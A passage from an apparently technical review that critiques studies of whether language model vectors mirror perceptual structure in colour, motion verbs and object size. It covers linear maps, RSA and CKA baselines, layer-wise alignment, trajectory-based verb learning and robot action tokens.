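The linear map gave much stronger results. Its selectivity, the explained variance minus the score on shuffled chips, was between 0.74 and 0.78 at the best layers of all three models in all three contexts. With fastText and the PMI counts, it was 0.70 to 0.72. Abdou and colleagues conclude that the map succeeds because of information in the word vectors rather than memorisation.

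A little algebra strengthens the objection that random word vectors might do just as well. Write P for the table of naming proportions, with 330 rows for the chips and 18 columns for the words, and V for the table of word vectors, with one row per word. Since each chip's vector is a weighted average of its names' vectors, the chip vectors are X = PV, and the map's predictions are

XW = (PV)W = P(VW)

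VW is a table with 18 rows and three columns that gives each word a position in CIELAB. A linear map can send 18 linearly independent vectors to any 18 positions, and random vectors with 1,024 entries are practically always linearly independent. So, apart from the penalty on large weights, the map can make exactly the same predictions whether the vectors come from BERT or from a random number generator. Fitting the map only requires finding a good position for each word and placing each chip at the average of its names' positions.

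Suppose "green" and "blue" have random vectors, and the fitting data include some chips that everyone calls green and some that everyone calls blue. The map learns to send the "green" vector to the middle of the greens and the "blue" vector to the middle of the blues. If half of the people call a new chip green and half call it blue, its vector is halfway between the two random vectors. The map therefore places it halfway between the greens and the blues, which is roughly where it belongs. The information that makes this prediction good came from the 51 people who named the chips.

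The control with shuffled chips cannot rule this out, because random word vectors would fail the shuffled task just as BERT's do. The right control would give each word a random vector, leave the chips where they are, and refit the map. Abdou and colleagues did not run this control in their paper or its appendices, and neither did the later colour studies that build on their work. The objection is therefore only an algebraic argument, and nobody has measured how much of the 0.78 random vectors would reproduce.

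If the map's selectivity measured how closely the arrangement of the words resembles that of the colours, it should be low where RSA finds no resemblance. On isolated words, tau averaged 0.01 or 0.02 in all three models, yet selectivity averaged 0.73 in BERT and RoBERTa and 0.64 in ELECTRA. Among the four small BERT models, tau was 0.08 in the smallest and 0.16 in the largest, but their best selectivities were 0.73 and 0.74. Since selectivity hardly changes with the source of the vectors, it probably depends mostly on something else, possibly the naming proportions, which are the same in every case.

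Abdou and colleagues also report that 30 to 40 dimensions of the vectors are enough to explain 0.7 of the variance, almost as much as the full vectors explain. One would expect a similar result even if colour had no special place in the vectors, because 18 suitable dimensions are enough to give 18 words independent vectors. The result therefore doesn't show that colour occupies a small part of the space.

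The objection also applies to part of Abdou and colleagues' account of warm and cool colours. The map predicted warm chips (reds, oranges, yellows) better than cool ones (greens, blues). They link this to a 2017 study by Edward Gibson and colleagues, which found that people across many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently, apparently because the objects people care about tend to be warm and backgrounds tend to be cool. Abdou and colleagues conjecture that this bias carries over into text and then into the vectors.

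A simpler explanation is available for the chips. "Green" and "blue" each cover a large region of the chart, and the map can do little better than put every chip that everyone calls green in one place. Chips near the edge of the region then get poor predictions, whatever vector "green" has. The same goes for a correlation they found with surprisal, a measure of how hard it is to guess a chip c from the words w that people use for it:

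S(c) = Σ_w P(w | c) · log(1 / P(c | w))

P(c | w) is small when a word covers many chips, so surprisal is high for chips with broad names, which a map based on naming proportions would misplace. The correlation was also weak, between 0.12 and 0.17. The result for warm colours has some independent support, because the individual words for them also tended to have a higher tau in RSA, which uses the chips' naming proportions only to find the centre of each word.

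RSA therefore provides the better evidence from this experiment, even though its scores look much worse. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that models of language and of images converge on similar representations, repeated the colour test without the linear map. The paper gives a different reason for leaving out the map, that it distorts distances and "easily overfits with only 20 samples".

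### Loops and layouts

The same replication ended up with 20 colour words instead of 18, although it applied the same cut-off to the same naming data. It also replaced the templates with sentences such as "This color is red", because object names might bring in colours of their own. It used the distances between the resulting vectors in RoBERTa and a related model to compute a three-dimensional layout, then rotated, scaled and flipped this to fit CIELAB. The layouts look similar.

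*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* adds a comparison with pictures. It counts how often two colours occur within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, converts the counts to PMI, and uses these values to lay out the colours. This layout also resembles CIELAB, which the paper takes as a sign that co-occurrence leads to the same structure in text and in images. The parallel is looser than it looks, because similar colours occur together in photographs when neighbouring pixels belong to the same surface and differ only in shading, as they usually do. Shading doesn't explain why "red" and "orange" appear in similar sentences, and the experiment doesn't show what does.

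In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) looked for a simpler structure, the colour wheel. They took colour names from a large online survey, put each into a sentence, and used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each sentence into a vector. When they reduced the vectors from 3,072 dimensions to three, the colours formed a rough loop in the order of the wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red.

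An ordered loop is a weaker finding than matching distances, because stretching part of a loop changes the distances but not the order. Modell and colleagues tested the distances too, by measuring along the loop from one colour to another and comparing the result with the angle between the two on the colour wheel. The same kind of comparison for dates of the year gave a correlation of 0.97, but for colours they call a match only "weakly plausible". They had also made the task easier by removing pale and greyish colours, names taken from fruits and gemstones, and some outliers. The remaining colours differed mainly in hue, so there was little other variation for the three dimensions they kept to capture.

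*Color Me Correctly* (2025), a paper on image generators, found the same mixture of order and distortion in the text embeddings of eleven basic colour terms. The embeddings clustered by hue, but the distances between them correlated only weakly with distances in any of six colour spaces, including CIELAB. Colour naming may cause some of the distortion. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that in vision-language models, which process images as well as text, 100 hues spaced evenly around the colour wheel also formed a loop, but the hues called green in English bunched tightly.

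### Names that people invent

Most of these experiments use single, familiar words, but people describe colours much more freely. In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023) tested whether the match still holds for freer descriptions. They took colour names from a website where anyone can name a colour, and filtered them to 953,522 English descriptions of up to five words, such as "red pine brown" and "mysterious skyscape".

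Loyola and colleagues scored each description for subjectivity and concreteness, using existing word lists and a rule-based program, then measured alignment separately for descriptions with similar scores. They tested the language models BERT, RoBERTa and T5, with fastText for comparison. The linear map explained little overall, and less as the descriptions became more subjective. fastText again did well compared with the language models. They suggest that it handles rare words better because it builds vectors from fragments of words.

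Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, which has to find the pairing of names and colours by itself, gave a similar result. However, the version used compares colours by the cosine of the angle between their coordinates. Greys differ only in lightness, so a very dark grey and a near-white count as identical. This makes the alignment score hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the linear map.

About 43 per cent of the descriptions contained a colour word. With BERT, the map scored 0.401 on these and 0.381 on the rest, a smaller gap than one would expect. This makes sense if the map can learn from any recurring word. "Apple" occurs often enough in names for reds that a map fitted on thousands of descriptions can learn where apple colours tend to lie, just as it can for "green". As with the chips, this would require only that "apple" have a recognisable vector.

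A narrower comparison among the yellows supports the same conclusion. Fitted separately, descriptions that mention the sun, sunsets or sunrises scored 0.81, those about bananas 0.74 and those about taxis 0.53. Fitted together, the three groups scored 0.45. Within a group, most descriptions share one word, so the map has to fit only the effect of the modifiers. When the groups are combined, it also has to fit the differences between the shared words, and the fit is worse.

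In the same paper, the models did much better at filling in a missing comparative. Given nine examples in the prompt, they had to complete a sentence like "rotten meat red is [blank] than ripe red pepper" with one of 81 comparatives, here "darker". They often ranked the right word first, and the subjectivity of the colour descriptions made little difference. Loyola and colleagues interpret the contrast as evidence that the models have structured colour language but cannot translate it into colour. However, the models may score well simply by favouring common answers such as "darker" and "lighter", so the contrast may be smaller than it seems.

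### Alignment from layer to layer

The 2026 study by Loyola and colleagues follows colour descriptions through every layer of six more recent models. Five process only text (Gemma-2 in two sizes, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), and the sixth, PaliGemma2-3B, also takes images. All six date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards. The main dataset contains 8,521 descriptions in ten languages. More than half are in English, and most are plain phrases such as "light orange". A second dataset of 21,364 descriptions in six languages comes from the website with the invented names.

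For the English phrases and the invented names, CKA with CIELAB peaked at about 0.2 between layers 0 and 6 and had fallen by about 80 per cent by the last layer. The Munsell chips gave higher values that persisted into later layers. The first three columns of figures below come from five random samples of English phrases, which Loyola and colleagues limited to 122 items each to match the Munsell set. The last two come from splitting the English phrases by whether they contain one of the eleven basic colour terms.

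| Model | Peak CKA | Layer of peak | Last layer | Peak with basic term | Peak without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 4.4 (average) | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Phrases with a basic term peak about four times as high as the others, though for Gemma-2-2B this rests on only 27 phrases of each kind. Loyola and colleagues infer that words like "green" anchor a description to a region of colour space. On their account, early layers gather associations such as "sky blue" that happen to track perception, and later layers discard what isn't needed to predict the next word. They call the stretch of high alignment in the early to intermediate layers a "perceptual window".

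The layer numbers suggest a less interesting reading, that the alignment may already be present in the tokens' stored vectors. In the samples of 122, alignment peaks at layer 0 in three of the five models and at layer 1 in another. At layer 0, the model has not yet used any context, so the vector for a description is the average of its tokens' stored vectors. If alignment is highest there, the first thing to explain is why these averages resemble colours.

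Shared words would be enough. Give every word a random vector of length 1, with all the vectors at right angles to each other. "Dark green" and "light green" both contain "green", and the cosine between their averages is

(dark + green) · (light + green) / (√2 · √2) = 1/2

because the only product that isn't zero is that of "green" with itself. "Dark green" and "bright red" have no word in common, so their cosine is 0. The greens therefore come out close together and far from the reds, as they do in CIELAB, although the vectors contain nothing about colour. Modifiers can help as well, since two colours called "dark" are at least both dark.

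Shared words would also produce a gap between phrases with and without a basic colour term. The 2,916 English phrases that contain a basic term use only eleven such terms, so many pairs share their most informative word. Phrases without one, such as "dull teal" and "shark skin", share words much less often. It is unknown how much of the fourfold gap comes from shared words. One could find out by giving each token a random vector and repeating the analysis, or by comparing only descriptions that have no token in common. Loyola and colleagues shuffled the colours among the descriptions as a check, but this removes the effect of shared words along with all other effects, so it cannot separate them.

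The layers at which the scores peak support the suspicion. For phrases with a basic term, all five models peak at layer 0 or 1. For phrases without one, the peak comes at layer 3 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen, layer 6 in the larger Gemma and layer 27 in Mistral. Some processing seems to help when repeated colour words can't account for the score. The scores for phrases without a basic term are only 0.07 to 0.10, so this is at most a hint that the models compute something about colour from context.

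### Why alignment might fall

The decline towards the output may have causes other than the one Loyola and colleagues propose. Most models place a special start token before the text. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that this token's hidden state grows to 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual size, typically within the first few layers. Their models included earlier or related versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the token's hidden state also points in nearly the same direction for every input after one early layer.

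If the average includes the start token, that token overwhelms the description. If its vector is 1,000 times as long as an ordinary token's, a 0.1% change in it is as large as the whole contribution of "green". Loyola and colleagues average over all tokens except padding (blank tokens that bring texts to equal length) and don't mention leaving out the start token. If they kept it, alignment could drop after the first layers even though the hidden state for "green" was unchanged.

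This would explain low scores in the middle layers better than low scores at the end, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the sizes of the vectors even out again in roughly the last 15 per cent of layers. An older finding may be more relevant to those layers. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that between one and five dimensions with extreme values dominate the cosine in the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and another model of that generation. When they removed a single dimension from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new cosines explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones.

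The remedy was to standardise the vectors by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Earlier studies had found that the later layers of these models agree poorly with people's judgments of how similar two words are. After standardisation, most of this apparent decline disappeared. The colour profiles were computed from cosines without this correction, so nobody knows whether it would flatten them too. Until someone runs that test, which takes little compute, the claim that later layers discard colour structure is premature.

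Loyola and colleagues offer a further explanation based on effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the vectors spread over. Across layers, its correlation with their scores was between 0.76 and nearly 1. They conclude that late layers compress the vectors and lose fine distinctions. But a dominant start token would also lower the effective rank, so we can't tell from the correlation which came first. In small sets, effective rank and the scores are also linked statistically, because the chance level of CKA rises with the number of dimensions in use. For 122 items and vectors of a few thousand dimensions, the approximation by Murphy and colleagues gives a chance level of about 0.15. It applies to linear CKA and is only a rough guide here, but most of the last-layer scores in the table are no higher than 0.15. For the several thousand English phrases, the chance level is about 0.01,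 so the decline on the full set must have another cause.

### Agreement across languages

Loyola and colleagues also asked whether a model arranges colours the same way when they are described in different languages. For each pair of languages, they took colours described in both and computed the CKA between the two sets of vectors. The averages ranged from 0.56 in PaliGemma2 to 0.71 in Llama at layer 0, and from 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. Because these scores are higher than the score of about 0.2 for CIELAB, they conclude that the models learn an arrangement of colours that languages partly share but that perception does not determine.

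The two sets of scores can't be compared in this way, because the chance level of CKA depends heavily on the number of dimensions. CIELAB has three, while each set of hidden states has thousands. The Portuguese list has only 164 descriptions, so a comparison with Portuguese can involve at most 164 colours. For 164 items, the same approximation gives a chance CKA of about 0.13 when one of two random spaces has three dimensions, and more than 0.9 when both have a few thousand. The observed scores are lower, presumably because real hidden states use far fewer dimensions than they have, but the bias still clearly favours the comparison between languages.

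Some of the agreement at layer 0 may come from shared spelling. The Portuguese descriptions include "navy", and French "violet" is spelled like the English word, so the model looks up the same stored vectors for these words. Loyola and colleagues mention shared pieces of words as a source of the early agreement. Comparing languages with different scripts, such as Russian and Korean, would be a cleaner test than averaging over all pairs.

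In Gemma-2-9B, the agreement between languages starts at 0.62, drops to 0.13 halfway through the layers and recovers to 0.47 at the end. It would be strange for a model to lose a shared arrangement of colours and then regain it. The same pattern would appear without any such change if a start token dominated the averages in the middle layers and shrank again near the output.

### What the colour probes add

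If the layers with high alignment hold a model's most useful information about colour, probes should be most accurate at those layers. Loyola and colleagues trained linear probes on six tasks, such as sorting descriptions into warm and cool colours, and report that accuracy was higher at layers with higher alignment. On the warm–cool task, where guessing would give 50 per cent, Mistral reached 96.7 per cent at layer 6, Llama 95.0 at layer 4 and Qwen 90.8 at layer 2.

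They say that alignment peaks at these layers. But in their own samples of 122 phrases, it peaks at layer 0 in all three models, as it does in a separate test with up to 1,000 phrases. The best layer therefore differs slightly between the two measures, perhaps because a few layers of processing join the pieces of a word like "turquoise", or combine "blue" and "green" in "blue-green". That would help a probe without making the overall arrangement more like CIELAB.

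The correlations between alignment and accuracy are weak overall, with an average size of 0.38. The headline figure is 0.70, for Llama on the invented names. Its p-value of 0.035 implies that it was calculated from only about nine layers. It is one of 120 correlations, one for each combination of four measures, five tasks and six pairings of model and dataset. Of these, 15 (12.5 per cent) were significant, while chance alone would produce about six. However, neighbouring layers of a model have similar vectors and the four measures overlap, so the 120 results are far from independent, and 15 is less of an excess than it appears.

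A probe can score well on the warm–cool task even if the vectors it reads are not arranged anything like colour space. It can learn word by word that descriptions containing "red" or "orange" are warm and those containing "blue" or "green" are cool. To show that it had learned more than these individual associations, the probe would have to classify descriptions whose colour words never appeared in its training data.

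## Motion verbs and the paths of moving objects

A single patch can show a colour, but a photograph of a ball on a slope doesn't reveal whether the ball is rolling, sliding or standing still, because motion takes time. Several verbs also tend to fit the same event. A cup knocked off a table falls, drops, tips and perhaps bounces, and "chase" and "flee" can describe one event from the perspectives of different participants. Languages also differ in which part of an event the verb describes. Zhou, Tarr and Yurovsky (2025), in *Quantifying the roles of visual, linguistic, and visual-linguistic complexity*, give the example of a bottle that "floated into the cave". The English verb describes the manner of motion, while its usual Spanish counterpart, "entró", describes the path, and an optional extra word can add that the bottle floated.

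Learning verbs from images is also difficult because images include the setting. In *Do Trajectories Encode Verb Meaning?*, Ebert, Sun and Pavlick (2022) mention an image of a person lying in the snow beside a snowboard, labelled "standing on a snowboard". A model trained on such images may learn what snow looks like and very little about standing. To avoid this, the paper replaces images with an object's trajectory, which is its position and rotation over time.

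### A room with one moving object

The recordings come from a physics simulation in a game engine. A virtual agent picks up, puts down, pushes, throws or hits a cube, sphere, capsule or cylinder. The object's mass, friction and bounciness change at random between three-minute sessions. The program controls only the agent's actions, so after a push the object may slide, roll, tumble or do all three, depending on the physics.

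The simulation runs at 60 frames per second, and each frame consists of ten numbers: three for the object's position, three for the position of the agent's hand and four for the object's rotation. A 1.5-second clip is therefore a table of 90 rows and 10 columns. It contains no colours, shapes or background.

Ebert and colleagues chose 24 verbs, including "fall", "roll", "slide", "carry" and "tumble", and asked crowdworkers questions such as "Does the object bounce?" about individual clips. Five people answered each question, and the majority answer became the label. There were 100 questions per verb, which gave 2,400 labels. On average, four verbs applied to a clip.

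The score is mean average precision. For each verb, a model ranks the test clips by its confidence that the verb applies. At each clip where the verb does apply, precision is the share of clips up to that rank that are correct, and the verb's score is the average of these shares. If three clips show rolling and the model ranks them first, second and fifth, the score for rolling is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3 ≈ 0.87. The final score is the mean over all verbs. Random guessing scores 41.4 per cent because many verbs apply to a large share of the clips.

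### Predicting motion without words

Before using any labels, Ebert and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict motion. It reads 90 frames one after the other, updating an internal state as it goes, and then has to predict the next 60. Training minimises

Σ_t γᵗ (y_t − ŷ_t)²

where y_t is the true frame t steps ahead, ŷ_t is the prediction and γ is 0.85. The discount is steep. An error half a second ahead counts less than 1 per cent as much as an error in the very next frame, so the network mostly learns to get the immediate future right. No words are involved, but predicting even a few frames is easier for a network that keeps track of how fast an object is moving and turning.

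They then froze the network and trained a linear probe on its outputs for each verb. For comparison, they trained the same kind of linear classifier on the raw numbers. They also trained a full network on the verb labels without pretraining.

| Approach | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | 41.4 |
| Linear classifier on raw trajectories | 65.3 |
| Network trained only on verb labels | 72.2 |
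| Pretrained network with probe | 76.3 |
| Pretrained network, fine-tuned on verb labels | 77.4 |

The raw trajectories already contain much information about the verbs. Pretraining adds 11 points, and further training the whole network on the verb labels adds only about one more. Ebert and colleagues meant the network trained only on labels as a rough upper limit on performance without pretraining. The pretrained network did better, but this is less surprising given how few labels the other network had to learn from.

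It's less clear how much of the 11 points comes from learning to predict motion. Even a network with random weights computes many nonlinear combinations of its input, and some of them may help a probe. Ebert and colleagues didn't test an untrained network, so their results don't separate this effect from the effect of pretraining.

### Falling, rolling and dropping

The verbs that raw trajectories capture well are "fall", "fall off", "fall over" and "pick up". This makes sense, because a linear classifier can only compute a sum of its inputs with fixed weights, and the height in the first frame minus the height in the last is such a sum.

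Pretraining considerably improved results for "roll", "slide", "turn", "flip", "throw", "toss", "put down" and "stop". Ebert and colleagues suggest that these verbs depend on manner, especially on how the object rotates, which a network has to work out from the raw numbers. A weighted sum of those numbers can't detect sideways movement in general, because if it goes up when a ball moves left, it goes down when the ball moves right. It also can't compare the movement with the amount of turning.

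The models still had difficulty with "drop", "bounce", "tip", "topple" and "spin". "Drop" is the most interesting because the judges agreed on it. A dropped object falls like any other, but someone must have let go of it. The ten numbers include the hand's position but not whether it is holding anything, and no model reliably inferred the release.

The high scores for "hit", "push" and "bump" mean little, because judges applied these verbs to so many clips that even random guesses score well. Ebert and colleagues therefore leave them out of the easy group, although their conclusion still names "push" as a verb that raw trajectories capture easily.

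Disagreement among the judges also limits the scores. They agreed most on verbs that involve gravity, such as "fall" and "drop", and least on "turn", "spin", "tip", "flip", "start" and "stop". If three people think an object spun and two think it didn't, the label is "yes", and a model that predicts "no" gets a lower score. Some of the apparent difficulty of "spin" is therefore probably noise in the labels. Comparing the models' scores with the judges' agreement rate doesn't show how much, because the agreement rate for five yes-or-no answers can't fall below 60 per cent, whereas average precision can.

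### Are pictures worse?

The same simulation can also produce video, so trajectories and video can be compared fairly. Ebert, Sun and Pavlick (2023), in *Comparing Trajectory and Vision Modalities for Verb Representation*, expected video to do worse. They pretrained and fine-tuned the same kind of network on three inputs: the full trajectories, two-dimensional trajectories with only the screen positions of hand and object, and video frames converted into vectors by an image-recognition network. The margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

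| Input | All verbs (%) | "Fall" (%) | "Roll" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 41.2 ± 1.5 | 26.8 ± 4.6 | 41.4 ± 10.5 |
| 3D trajectory | 70.0 ± 1.5 | 96.6 ± 2.6 | 60.3 ± 5.9 |
| 2D trajectory | 69.9 ± 3.1 | 95.2 ± 3.6 | 60.6 ± 7.6 |
| Video frames | 68.2 ± 3.0 | 87.7 ± 4.3 | 70.3 ± 5.2 |

The three inputs did about equally well overall. Combining video with full trajectories gave 71.7, which was not significantly better. Pictures and full trajectories differed significantly only on "fall" and "roll". The video model missed some falls when the object was hidden or hard to see against the background, but it did better on "roll". Ebert and colleagues found that many of the disputed cases were round objects that slid without rolling. The video model may have done better on these because judges tend to say a ball rolls however it moves, and only the video shows that the object is a ball.

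The two-dimensional trajectories contain no rotation, yet they did as well on "roll" as the full ones. This counts against the earlier suggestion that such verbs are learnable because of rotation. The network may rely on something simpler, such as how quickly the object slows down.

The result doesn't show that ordinary photographs are free of the snowboard problem. The simulated room looks much the same in every clip, so the setting gives no clue to the verb.

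### Adding the language model

Neither study tests a language model. Both use verbs only as labels, so the scores would be the same if "roll" were called "verb 12". The experiments show that English verbs distinguish motions by differences that are present in the motion itself. This must be true for verb vectors to match trajectories, but the experiments don't show whether they do.

One could test this with a method like that of the colour experiments, starting by representing each clip as a vector x_i. The 900 raw numbers are a poor choice because two rolls that differ only in direction would be far apart. The state of the pretrained network would probably work better, as would features that don't depend on place or direction, such as path length, total rotation and loss of height.

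Next, each verb v needs a centre, like the average position of the chips that people call "green":

c_v = Σ_i p_vi x_i / Σ_i p_vi

Here p_vi is the share of judges who said the verb applies to clip i. The distances between the 24 centres form a table of 276 pairs. For the second table, one would put the verbs into templates such as "the object rolls" and "the object slides", and measure the distances between the verbs' hidden states at each layer. RSA can then compare the two tables, and repeating the comparison with shuffled verbs gives the chance level. "Fall", "fall off" and "fall over" should count only once, because the shared word alone would make their vectors similar.

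This design can mislead because the judges often applied several verbs to one clip. Two averages are similar if they share many vectors, even random ones, as with colour phrases that share a word. If two verbs applied to equally many clips and shared a fraction s of them, random clip vectors would give their centres a cosine of about s. The judges applied "hit", "push" and "bump" together more than 90 per cent of the time. The centres of these verbs would nearly coincide even if the clip vectors contained no information about motion, and a language model that gave the verbs similar vectors would appear to match the trajectories.

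A fair test would therefore repeat the analysis with random clip vectors and the same judgments, and count only how much better the real trajectories do. Another option is to calculate each verb's centre from different clips, but this requires many more labels than the dataset has.

### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have run this comparison on recorded trajectories. Zhou and colleagues came closest in a study of why children learn nouns before verbs. They represented 210 nouns and 210 verbs by vectors from a language model and by vectors of images, and measured how well the arrangement of the word vectors agreed with that of the image vectors. With one image and one use of each word, the agreement for verbs was only 0.009, which was higher than for 59.8 per cent of random pairings of words with images. The figure for nouns was 75.6 per cent. When they averaged eight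 images per verb and enough uses of the word, the verbs came close to the nouns, and the correct pairing had higher agreement than nearly all random ones.

They conclude that verbs are hard to learn because their examples vary so much, and that verb use is not badly aligned with what people see. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is weaker, because beating nearly all random pairings shows some agreement but not necessarily a lot. Their main experiment also uses still images, so much of the agreement may come from the setting, such as the waves that appear in both pictures of surfing and sentences about it.

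Older work compared word vectors with motion more directly. Paulius, Eales and Sun (2020), in *A Motion Taxonomy for Manipulation Embedding*, described kitchen and workshop actions with 17-digit binary codes that record, for example, whether the tool touches the object and whether it moves in a line or rotates. They plotted the codes and Word2Vec's vectors in two dimensions and compared them by eye. Word2Vec put "pour" next to "tap", presumably because water pours from taps, although tapping something is mechanically closer to poking it. It did better with "cut", "slice" and "chop". A language model that reads "tap" in a sentence would be less likely to confuse the verb with the noun. *Action2Vec* (2019) calculated a rank correlation between verb similarities from videos and from Word2Vec, but words had also influenced its video vectors, so some agreement was expected.

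The brain-imaging study *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* (Han, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) built both kinds of table for the same 90 video clips, one from the motion in the image and one from Word2Vec vectors of verbs that describe the clips, and compared each with brain activity. Of the study's nine models, image motion was the best match for early visual cortex. The verb table was a better match than one based on nouns and adjectives everywhere except early visual cortex. This hints that the motion and verb tables have little in common, although motion in the image also includes things that verbs don't describe, such as where on the screen something happens.

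In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) used an agent instead of trajectories. They trained it to follow 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key" and "escape from the red ball", by copying a demonstrator in a simple grid world. Its vectors for the instructions started without knowledge of language, so only the actions shaped them. For each instruction, Milano and Nolfi compared the 15 nearest neighbours in the agent's space with those in a language model's. About 70 per cent matched for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, compared with roughly 14 per cent by chance. They interpret this as evidence that language and action converge on a shared organisation of meaning.

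The figures for smaller neighbourhoods suggest a more limited agreement, on broad groups of instructions but hardly at all on which are closest within them. With Llama, the overlap was 0.04 for the single nearest neighbour, 0.25 for the nearest five, 0.47 for ten and 0.70 for fifteen. These values are close to the 0.05, 0.24, 0.48 and 0.71 (1/21, 5/21, 10/21 and 15/21) expected if each instruction had the same 21 nearest neighbours in both spaces, but in unrelated orders.

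Shared words could produce such groups. The instructions combine six verb phrases with six colours and three objects, so each has the same verb phrase as 17 others. Milano and Nolfi compared their results with random vectors for whole sentences, which do not reflect shared words. Random vectors for individual words would be a better baseline. The most informative test would be whether a language model, like the agent, puts "go to" closer to "move towards" than to "escape from".

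### Verbs in the movements of a robot arm

*Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) used 27,271 recordings of people steering a real robot arm by remote control, with human-written instructions such as "fold the cloth in half". The instructions contain 17 main verbs. At each moment of a recording, seven numbers describe the arm's movement, its rotation and whether the gripper is open.

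Li and colleagues summarised the recordings using about 63 features that describe how the arm moved but not where, and found a typical profile for each verb. In "reach", the arm descends in an almost straight line; in "push", the gripper stays open most of the time; and in "sweep", the arm travels a long way while holding something. Features like these would suit the verb centres in the missing comparison.

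They also asked whether the motion says anything about the verb that pictures don't. For this they used mutual information,

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the verb before seeing any data X, and H(Y | X) is what remains afterwards. They estimated the latter from how well a classifier predicted the verb. The initial uncertainty was 2.72 bits. The motion removed 1.26 bits, the first and last pictures removed 1.48, and both together removed 1.54. Motion therefore adds only 0.06 bits to what the two pictures provide, while the pictures add 0.28 to the motion. This fits the simulated results, where pictures did about as well as trajectories.

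About two thirds of the extra 0.06 bits come from "move" and "put", the two most common verbs. Li and colleagues think that these verbs can lead to similar end states but differ in how people carry them out. Another possibility is that operators who preferred "move" steered differently from those who preferred "put", since the operators wrote the instructions themselves. The data would then reflect differences between operators as much as differences in what the verbs mean.

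Li and colleagues examined what happens to this information inside robot models. Many of these models convert movements into a limited set of codes, or action tokens, so that a language model can predict movements the way it predicts words. Training usually rewards codes that allow the movement to be reconstructed accurately. Li and colleagues found that such codes lose information about the verb, and that greater compression generally loses more of it. *SALA* (2026) describes a similar failure. For three selected pairs of actions, codes trained only on reconstruction grouped the clips by whether the scene was tidy or randomised, while codes trained with language grouped them by action.

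Li and colleagues propose a remedy, SALT, which also trains the codes so that a frozen language model can reproduce the instruction from them. Some codes then became specific to a verb, including one with 98 per cent of its uses in "flip" recordings. In simulated tests, a robot model with these codes succeeded in 71.9 per cent of 96 attempts, compared with 42.7 per cent for the same design without this added language training.

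SALT recovers common verbs better than rare ones. A classifier using its codes identified the right verb 58.7 per cent of the time, about as often as one using the original movements (58.0). When every verb was given equal weight, the classifier using SALT's codes scored 39.1, well below the 53.0 for the original movements and only slightly above the 37.3 for codes made without language. Because SALT's training pushes the codes towards language, their agreement with verbs is not evidence that a model trained on text alone arranges its verbs like movements.

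### Manner and path in what models answer

Recent tests of motion in language models mostly score the models' answers rather than examine their vectors. An early example, *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models* (Wicke and Wachowiak, 2024), had models choose a direction for each of 30 verbs, such as "lifted" or "pushed", and compared the choices with those of 173 students. GPT-4's preference for horizontal or vertical correlated with the students' at 0.58 when the options were words and at about 0.82 when they were arrow symbols. With the original drawings, its image-reading version reached only about 0.57, and two open models that also took images showed no correlation. The drawings were abstract diagrams, so the image results may reflect how well the models read diagrams more than what they know about verbs.

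*How Much Do Large Language Models Know about Human Motion?* (Li, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of movement in finer detail by having models control an animated human figure. The models first wrote a plan for a movement and then chose a position for each body part at each step. Human judges gave GPT-4o's plans 4.68 out of 5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at choosing positions, with 73.5 per cent correct, but its finished animations scored 3.29, compared with 4.57 for those based on positions chosen by people. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. One would expect text to teach models more about planning movements than about positioning body parts, since people often write that someone raised an arm but rarely mention the angle of the elbow.

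The linguistic distinction between manner and path has received less attention. *Using AI to replicate human experimental results* (2025) includes a choice between manner and path verbs, but in sentences about time, such as hours that "crawled" or "rushed" by. In *A Scalable Tool for Measuring Manner and Result Verbs*, Singh, Gusain and colleagues (2026) use language models to label verbs as describing either the manner of an action or its result, and say that borderline cases still need checking.

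*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models correctly infer that someone who "was crossing" a street may never have reached the other side. When the context ruled out the expected outcome, models answered correctly 46 per cent of the time for verbs of motion towards a goal, but only 18 per cent for verbs of creation and 21 per cent for changes of state. Yet the models' vectors for "was crossing" and "crossed" were relatively similar, with a median similarity of about 0.78. Models answered most accurately for the verbs whose two forms had similar vectors, so the distance between two vectors can be a poor guide to whether a model will distinguish the events.

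## Size, weight and other properties of objects

No single entry in a word's vector holds an object's size or weight, although each can be described by one number and so may seem an easier case than colour or motion. "Horse" lies near "saddle" and "stable" for reasons unrelated to weight, and its distance from "tiger" combines size with danger, habitat and other things text associates with the two animals. To test for one property, an experimenter first has to separate it from the rest.

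### A line from "small" to "big"

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, do this by subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "big". The difference s points in the direction in which the two words differ, and an animal's size score is its position along that direction:

score(w) = (v_w · s) / ‖s‖, with s = v_big − v_small

Dividing by ‖s‖, the length of s, only changes the units. If vectors had two entries, with "small" at (1, 1) and "big" at (4, 5), then s would be (3, 4) and its length would be 5.

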